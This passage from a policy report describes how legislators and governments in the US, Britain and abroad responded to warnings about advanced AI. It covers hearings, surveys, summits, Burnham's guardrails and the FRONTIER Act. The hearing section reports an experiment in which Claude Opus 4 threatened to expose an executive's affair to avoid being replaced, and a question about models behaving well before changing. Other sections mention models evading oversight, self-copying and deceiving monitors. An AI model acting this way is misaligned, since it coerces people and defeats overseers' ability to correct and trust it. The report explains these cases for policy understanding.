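Two other surveys polled people closer to Congress, but on different questions. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the congressional aides surveyed wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules. The research firm Penta Group asked 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff where they get their information, and 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Hawkins,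 *AI use surges among policymakers*, 2026). Some of the people deciding what to do about AI are therefore using it to form their opinions, but neither percentage measures how dangerous they think it is.

### A scan of every member of Congress

*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), posted on the online forum LessWrong on 16 January, used AI models to score members of Congress on their public statements about AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements, and GPT-4o then scored how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how far they focused on competition with China. On the China scale, 0 meant that a member did not mention China or consider it relevant, 50 that it was one motive among several, and 100 that it was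 the only motive. The analysis, which cost about $300, also compared the scores with ratings of each member's political ideology.

The first model found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The author judged that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously. The post names ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, with no obvious partisan split.

The parties differed more in what they feared. The scores for existential risk looked mostly like noise, but most of the highest scorers were Democrats. Many members in both parties discussed AI with China in mind, and the most conservative members were more likely to focus on China alone. *What Washington Says About AGI* labels the 21 named members along similar lines. It describes 14 as concerned about safety, some only tentatively, and nine of those are Democrats. It describes the other seven as mainly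 worried about losing a race, usually with China, and six of those are Republicans.

The scan has serious weaknesses, several of which its author admitted. The scores are noisy, and "safety" sometimes meant something other than extinction. Senator Chris Murphy, for instance, was counted as partly concerned about safety, although he spoke more about jobs and AI's spiritual effects. The author checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but only spot-checked the scores and published the results informally, without peer review.

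A reader who had recently started working in politics pointed out that public statements differ from beliefs, and that a politician can express concern about a danger while voting against every bill that addresses it. Silence is also ambiguous, since some of the 151 may have had strong opinions that they kept to themselves or that the search missed.

The most reliable finding is probably that few members had said much about AGI, because a rough search is enough to show this and it depends less on the scoring, but even that may have changed. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September 2026 members of both parties were suggesting proposals amid fears that developers could lose control of their models.

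### What members say when questioned

A speech or press release may owe more to a politician's staff than to the politician. Members also prepare for committee meetings, but there they have to respond to answers they may not have expected.

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned the defence scholar Thomas Mahnken, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about AI. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that the chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by comparing AI to the space race. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described it as humanity fighting "a rogue AI army". He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe.

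Krishnamoorthi had prepared his film clip and posters, so a later exchange reveals more about what legislators believe. Clark had told the committee about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair, and in some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies study such behaviour and publish what they find.

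Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for months and then change. Clark said it could, and that checking one model for this would take a team at his company about a month. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

Dusty Johnson, another Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". But he then asked whether putting data centres abroad was risky and whether attention to safety would slow America down. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, also took superintelligence seriously, and wanted the country to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". Both men saw the prospect of very powerful AI as more reason for America to build it first.

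In his written testimony, Beall (2025) distinguished a race with China for commercial dominance from a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation". Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, took up the distinction. According to *Washington is waking up to AGI*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, she asked whether loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an AI that the whole world would have to contain. Transformer said the members' awareness would have been unthinkable months earlier. That may be true of this committee, but its members work on China, so their remarks are a poor guide to how common concern about either race was in the rest of the House.

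On 16 April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a less formal roundtable. Congress had paid AI little attention since a series of closed Senate briefings in the previous Congress, and much of what senators learned there had since become outdated, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

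*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) is a news report on the website of Representative Dave Min, who took part in the gathering. In it, Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would act in time and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire".

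Crane was the only one of the eight members in that report who asked directly about destruction, although the headline described the meeting in those terms. Others raised pornographic deepfakes, government data in chatbots, energy use, and the possibility that an AI system would refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force. Eric Burlison, a Republican, compared AI in factories to *Star Trek* and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

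### Four positions and their reasons

**Some members of Congress believe AI poses an existential risk.** Sanders relies on developers' testimony, and said after Coxon resigned that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future, Common Dreams reported. Bill Foster, a Democrat and physicist, relies more on his own experience. He programmed neural networks at the Fermilab physics laboratory in the 1990s and says he has followed the exponential growth of AI's abilities for decades. Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, has said AI could "destroy the world, literally".

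*What Washington Says About AGI* treats Foster, Lieu and Don Beyer, a Democrat studying for a master's degree in machine learning, as evidence that people who know the technology fear it. Three people are too few to show this, and most of the other worried members in the post have no technical background.

The Republican Josh Hawley objects to AI partly on cultural grounds. "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," he has said, referring to the idea of using technology to transcend human limits. Someone who holds that view might oppose superintelligence even if its developers could prove they controlled it. Hawley and Sanders can therefore support similar restrictions without agreeing on what is wrong with the technology.

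**Others see mainly a race with China.** Nancy Mace, a Republican, has said that if America falls behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". They reason that American caution gives little protection if a hostile government builds the most powerful systems first. Clark gave this view some support in June 2025, telling the committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek tested its models for loyalty to party doctrine but did no other safety work. Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk, but he offered no evidence.

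The disagreement between members who focus on beating China and those who want a pause depends on whether the winner of the race could control the AI it built. If it could, getting there first matters a great deal, but otherwise winning may only decide which country loses control. One politician quoted on the If Anyone Builds It page *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, which collects alarmed statements about AI, called the contest "the race to be the first to lose control". Members who talk only about China seldom address this possibility, and those who want a pause have to explain how they would make China stop as well.

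**A third group wants caution without slowing AI down.** Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, seems to belong here, though the evidence is thin. The scan classes him as concerned about safety but still very focused on China. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* reports that he asked about strategic surprise from automated AI research at the June 2025 hearing. That question fits both concerns, because automated research could give a rival a sudden lead or produce a system that nobody understands.

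At the same hearing, Seth Moulton, a Democrat, said he wanted America to win the AI race and also to seek an international agreement, similar to the Geneva Conventions, that would limit the most dangerous uses of AI.

This position depends on safety not slowing AI development much. When Johnson asked about this, the witnesses disagreed. Clark said his company had seen no trade-off so far, and that safer products would sell better, just as seat belts and airbags had helped sell cars. Mahnken said that putting too much weight on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. But a seat belt protects the customer who pays for it, whereas losing control of AI would harm everyone, not only customers, so companies have less commercial reason to prevent it.

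**Finally, some think extreme predictions discredit the speaker.** The senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong took this view, though none of the members quoted from the two committee meetings put it that way. It is a reasonable rule of thumb for a busy politician who hears many exaggerated warnings, but an alarming prediction can still be right.

In 2024, the two leaders of the House's AI task force made a better objection. Jay Obernolte, its Republican chair, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said more lawmakers were questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Lieu, his co-chair, conceded that "maybe we should be scared" of frontier models, but said he would need to know what harm Congress was trying to stop before he could legislate. He later backed the off-switch bill,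 which is aimed at one particular harm.

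## How presidents and prime ministers have responded

Presidents and prime ministers can respond to warnings about AI without waiting for legislators to vote. Since 2023 the British and American governments have held summits, founded institutes, issued orders and collected promises from companies. Few of these measures legally required AI companies to do anything, and a new American president cancelled the most important one on his first day in office.

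### What a government can do without a new law

Summits, institutes, executive orders and voluntary agreements with companies do not require new laws. A US president can also use powers Congress granted in earlier statutes, such as those over exports or defence production. Leaders can do all of this within weeks.

Executive action can end as quickly as it begins. A president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and was not established by an act of parliament, so a minister could close it or change its role. Companies can break voluntary promises no matter who is in office. A statute usually lasts longer because opponents must pass a repeal through the same stages as the original bill.

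A US president cannot count on Congress to pass the administration's bills, even when the president's party controls both chambers. A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons controls most of its timetable and can normally get a government bill through it. The main reason Britain has no law on frontier AI is therefore that its governments have not tried to pass one.

### Sunak's summit and Labour's promise

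Rishi Sunak, the Conservative British prime minister, said in a speech on 26 October 2023 that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he didn't think people should lose sleep over this yet. He refused to rush to regulate, asking how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. The following week he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release.

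Sunak's position was reasonable in 2023, when hardly any government employed people who could test such a model. But he never said how much the government would need to know before it legislated, so later ministers could keep using the same argument.

Labour promised binding regulation in its manifesto and won the July 2024 election under Keir Starmer. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025), an opinion article from within the party, complained that the government had still not introduced a bill. It blamed "competing priorities" and called for an act that would make pursuing superintelligence illegal, with the institute as the regulator.

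In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Sunak's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told the Munich Security Conference that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and he wanted the institute to concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, added that the institute would have a new team on criminal misuse and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

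The government's public message changed more than its research did. Critics could reasonably see the new name as a retreat from the concerns of Bletchley, but Kyle said in the same speech that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and the department quoted him as promising that the institute's work would not change.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

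Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. On 8 September, the day Coxon published his thread, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Ten Minute Rule bills rarely become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time.

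Three days later the campaign group ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They were only about one in twenty members of the two houses, but their experience of government made the request harder to dismiss as naive.

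The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Burnham had sounded cautious at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, when the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He also pointed out he had given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. If the Financial Times report was right, it exposed a weakness in Sunak's approach, because the institute has no legal power to demand a model.

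Narayan gave fuller reasons at Labour's autumn conference, where he claimed that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

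The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer can lawfully train a model on its own or licensed material. Copying without permission risks a civil lawsuit, but that is different from a ban on training.

Narayan's point about data centres is better, at least for now. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, a ban on building it there would prevent very little. But the bill would also cover deployment and operation, and its supporters want it partly for its effect abroad. They think Britain would be more convincing in asking other countries to ban superintelligence if it had already done so itself. That depends on how much the United States and China care about British law, and the supporters have offered little evidence on that.

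### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

Burnham became more ambitious about international action on AI in the weeks after he refused to support Sobel's bill. He told the United Nations on 22 September that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems, and he promised Labour's conference that he would put AI "centre stage" at the G20. The standards were to be voluntary. The AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, that it was not seeking to "mandate requirements for frontier developers".

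In late November a cyberattack forced some services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research. On Sunday the institute's directors wrote to him, and on Monday he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister.

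Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a conclusion from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). De Zoete and Burnikell believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

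Inc. Russia, a business news site, summarised the evidence in the letter. The directors focused on how much AI companies now use AI to build its successors:

- In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
- At OpenAI, the average researcher oversaw AI agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.
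- At neither company did the letter report AI developing a new model entirely on its own.

Their argument holds even without full recursive self-improvement. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The directors also warned that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn too late what the models can do. That is a serious problem for any law that applies only once a model is on sale.

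The directors acknowledged that a shortage of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of their figures also came from the developers, which have commercial reasons to exaggerate how productive their systems are. Working hours are also a poor measure of how much useful research an agent does. But even a generous correction for these problems would leave a large increase within a year.

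In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called for an urgent international agreement on four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
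4. AI serves the public, particularly in science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third could be turned into legal duties fairly easily, since an inspector can check whether a company reported an incident or let evaluators in. The first requires a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee, as the institute made clear in its letter. A government could make it meaningful by forbidding companies to build systems that fail the test, but Burnham did not propose this.

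He wants the G20 to adopt the guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, but he told the MPs that the world could not wait that long to act. The institute was due to publish draft standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the institute's finding that, by February 2026, the length of cyber task AI can complete on its own was doubling in less than five months, and that newer models are improving faster still. Even at a five-month doubling time, those tasks would become about five times as long during the wait for the summit.

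At home, Burnham created an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, and asked companies to cooperate with the institute. The only bill in his office's announcement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens rules for essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. It would help hospitals and energy companies withstand the kind of attack the benefits department suffered, but it would not require a frontier developer to show that it can control its models.

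### What changed Burnham's mind

The Financial Times said AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collects several explanations for the change. Tom Ough, writing for UnHerd, attributed it to the institute's letter and the attack on the benefits department. Politico's Andrew McDonald thought Downing Street also needed to show that it was in control of an issue that increasingly worried the public.

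The attack probably explains the timing of Burnham's shift better than the letter does. He called the heads of two AI companies the day before the date on the letter, and his office said his view came from conversations with them and the institute "over recent days". The letter may have repeated what he had already heard. His UN speech also shows that his position had begun to change in September, so the shift was less sudden than some coverage suggested.

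The attack was also different from the danger in the letter. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not established who they were, and nothing suggested that an AI system had escaped human control. He also said Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though he gave no breakdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The attack was a familiar kind of harm, but it seems to have made him more willing to talk about the less familiar danger in the letter.

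### Biden's order and Trump's discretion

Joe Biden went further than any British prime minister in imposing legal duties on developers. His Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a "compute threshold"), and to share the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials information but did not let them stop a company from training or releasing a model.

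Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Vice-President JD Vance explained the new approach at a summit in Paris three weeks later, saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors.

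That suspicion is reasonable when a rule applies to every company, because large companies can more easily afford lawyers. It is less convincing for Biden's threshold, which exempted small developers and applied to the large companies that Vance distrusted.

Trump has continued to use Vance's language. In September 2026 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts this remark with Burnham's warning. Trump's administration also tried to stop US states from regulating AI.

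But in practice, Trump's government has intervened more forcefully than Biden's did. In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the export controls to a struggle for influence between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government's testing body seems to have had little say, even though it had apparently tested the model days earlier.

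Trump's actions are consistent with his post if he objects to fixed rules more than to government control. A president with discretion can respond to a new model in days, without waiting for Congress or guessing in advance which capabilities will matter. But companies can't plan for decisions that depend on who influences the president, and the next president may decide differently. Export controls are also poorly suited to preventing loss of control, because they restrict who can receive a technology, and a dangerous system could cause harm inside the laboratory that built it.

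The testing body's history shows how vulnerable such an institution is to political decisions. Biden's administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Trump's administration has since renamed it twice. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Neither federal officials nor companies are legally required to follow its advice.

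After Anthropic's briefing on Mythos, Trump ordered a framework under which officials ask companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The columnist defends keeping the details secret, arguing that the checks mainly give the government an early look at new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That may be a good reason to keep particular weaknesses secret, but it hardly applies to the procedure itself.

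On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

On 30 November, a few hours after Burnham's appearance, Amodei, one of the signatories, published an essay urging Congress to give the government power to halt the development of a model too powerful to contain. He presumably did not think the accord was enough, since he asked for a law as well. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. According to the Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Anthropic had delayed training its own next model by at least six weeks.

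### Four summits, and less and less about catastrophe

The Bletchley meeting was the first in a series of summits. Their texts show how governments' stated, shared view of extreme risk changed.

| Summit | What governments agreed about extreme risk | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including through "unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
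| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risks could come from models that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission | 27 countries and the EU, but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | No warning of catastrophe; the text concentrates on access, work and sustainability | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A general call for secure and trustworthy AI, with an emphasis on voluntary measures | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

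The Seoul statement was the most precise about loss of control, because ministers named the behaviours that would worry them. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But the companies chose the thresholds themselves, and the governments had no power to enforce the promise.

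Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. Vance thought Europe was regulating too much. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain was asking for more on serious risks at almost the same time as Kyle was dismissing doomsayers in Munich.

The texts grew vaguer as more countries signed, partly because a larger group can agree on less. The hosts' priorities also mattered. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted poorer countries to share in AI's benefits, which is a fair demand from states that have no frontier developer and may never have one. The later texts are therefore weak evidence that governments had stopped believing in catastrophic risk, but they do show that those governments were unwilling to make addressing it a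 condition of agreement.

### Europe, the United Nations and China

In her State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's warning about the risk of extinction from AI. She also proposed a global panel of scientists to advise governments on AI.

Three years later she joined other leaders in backing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched on 21 September 2026. The leaders wanted companies to test models before release, give independent evaluators access and publish their safety protocols. They also asked UN members to explore creating a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reached certain levels of capability.

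Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia, but did not list the United States, China or Britain. The call is not binding, and its signatories left the capability thresholds to be negotiated later. Burnham's guardrails two months later addressed many of the same issues, but he offered companies the institute's help, whereas the 22 leaders wanted testing to be mandatory.

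On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on AI's dangers. Two days earlier, OpenAI had urged Washington to lead a worldwide effort on safety standards, according to Diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius*. The council is one of the few international bodies that can impose legal obligations on countries, but the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, can each veto its resolutions.

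China's official position is closer to the European one than its absence from the call suggests. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, the Chinese government asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups of countries that obstruct other countries' development of AI, an objection aimed at American export controls. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI.

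These statements are evidence that people in China are talking about the risk, contrary to the suspicion Thomas Mahnken voiced to Congress. They are much weaker evidence of what Chinese companies do. China also has an interest in favouring UN bodies, where it has more influence than at meetings led by the United States.

The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted that American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that after Trump and Xi Jinping met later that week, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called the latter simply an AI dialogue. A reporting channel could stop either side from mistaking a runaway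 AI agent for a deliberate attack. It would not slow the race between the two countries, and neither government agreed to limit what its companies build.

### Which statements led to binding duties?

Biden's reporting rule is the clearest case of a leader turning concern about advanced AI into a legal duty for frontier developers. He signed it two days before the Bletchley summit opened, so the summit's declaration cannot have caused it. Trump's export controls bound Anthropic, but they came from a dispute over particular models and set no general safety standard.

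The effect of von der Leyen's speech is harder to judge. The EU has a binding AI Act, but the Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than two years before she quoted the warning about extinction. Negotiators were still arguing about rules for the most capable models in autumn 2023, so her speech may have helped keep those rules in the text.

The effect of the promises made in Seoul is easier to trace. Companies published safety frameworks, and a California law later required large frontier developers to publish them. A voluntary commitment can give legislators a rule that companies have already shown they can follow. But it also tends to limit the law to what companies were willing to promise, and here the duty to publish a framework is much weaker than the pledge not to build a model whose risks are intolerable.

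After three years of leadership, Britain still has no binding duty of this kind, although its government could put one to a vote more easily than most. Its institute has still been useful. Companies have credited it with finding weaknesses in their models, and Sunak's decision to found it gave Burnham, as prime minister, a source of advice that did not depend on the companies' interpretation of their own results. That advice has persuaded Burnham to take the risk seriously, but he has so far asked companies to cooperate voluntarily.

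## What happens to AI safety bills in the US Congress

Congress has not yet passed a law that places safety duties on frontier developers. Since 2023, members have proposed measures ranging from incident reports to a ban on superintelligence. Most of their bills never left committee.

### The forums of 2023 and the Hawley–Blumenthal proposals

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. At the first, he asked the attendees, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whether government had a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap that proposed at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left safety rules to the ordinary committees. Those committees had produced no general AI law when that Congress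 ended in January 2025.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who led the Judiciary subcommittee that had questioned Altman, were more specific. In September 2023 they published a short framework that would require developers of advanced models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. The licensing scheme never became law. A related bill reached the Senate floor that December. It would have denied AI companies the immunity that protects websites from lawsuits over their users' posts. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected.

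The two senators tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers would have to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release or be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and has not become law either.

### The dispute over state laws

While Congress hesitated, state legislatures began to regulate AI, and the dispute in Washington shifted to preemption, or whether a federal rule should override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035.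 Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the association's own assumptions about adoption.

Companies reasonably complain about having to follow many different state laws. But without a federal standard, preempting those laws would leave no rules in their place, and three attempts at preemption faced that objection.

1. **A moratorium.** In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it.
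2. **An executive order.** On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. It told a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund.
3. **A request to Congress.** On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard".

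By then, members who wanted preemption needed votes, and members who wanted federal safety rules could offer theirs in exchange for those rules.

### A draft and its critics

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It covered the workforce and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and, in return, barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

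Trahan's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft did not distinguish between federalizing these laws and preempting them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group bought advertisements against it in Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but did not think it justified preempting state laws.

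Few organised interests were happy with the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make it harmful on balance.

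The sponsors then separated the frontier rules from the rest and narrowed the preemption clause. They introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), although Crowell & Moring date the introduction to June, when the draft came out. The changes won over at least some critics, including Nat Purser, who had disliked the draft but called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a quote published by Capitol Releases.

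### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's 2023 order. Larger companies have all the duties of smaller ones, plus additional duties.

| Developer | Extra conditions, over the previous three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
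| Frontier | None | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether safeguards are adequate |

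A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one had happened. Loss of control counts even if no one is hurt, although the bill does not define "loss of control". Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) also counts, as does serious deception by a model against its developer's monitoring. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

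The yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The largest developers would therefore also have to hire a verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would judge the framework itself and report at least every six months.

The bill would treat safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", taking account of the probability and size of both. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, a crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Two honest assessors could agree on every measurement and still reach opposite verdicts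 if one thought loss of control was a thousand times more likely than the other did.

The bill's strongest power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has two stages:

- **A provisional order** needs only a preliminary judgement and lapses after 45 days at the latest. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too close.
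- **A final order** needs a written finding with reasons. It lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. A federal court in Washington could overturn it.

Anyone who broke an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

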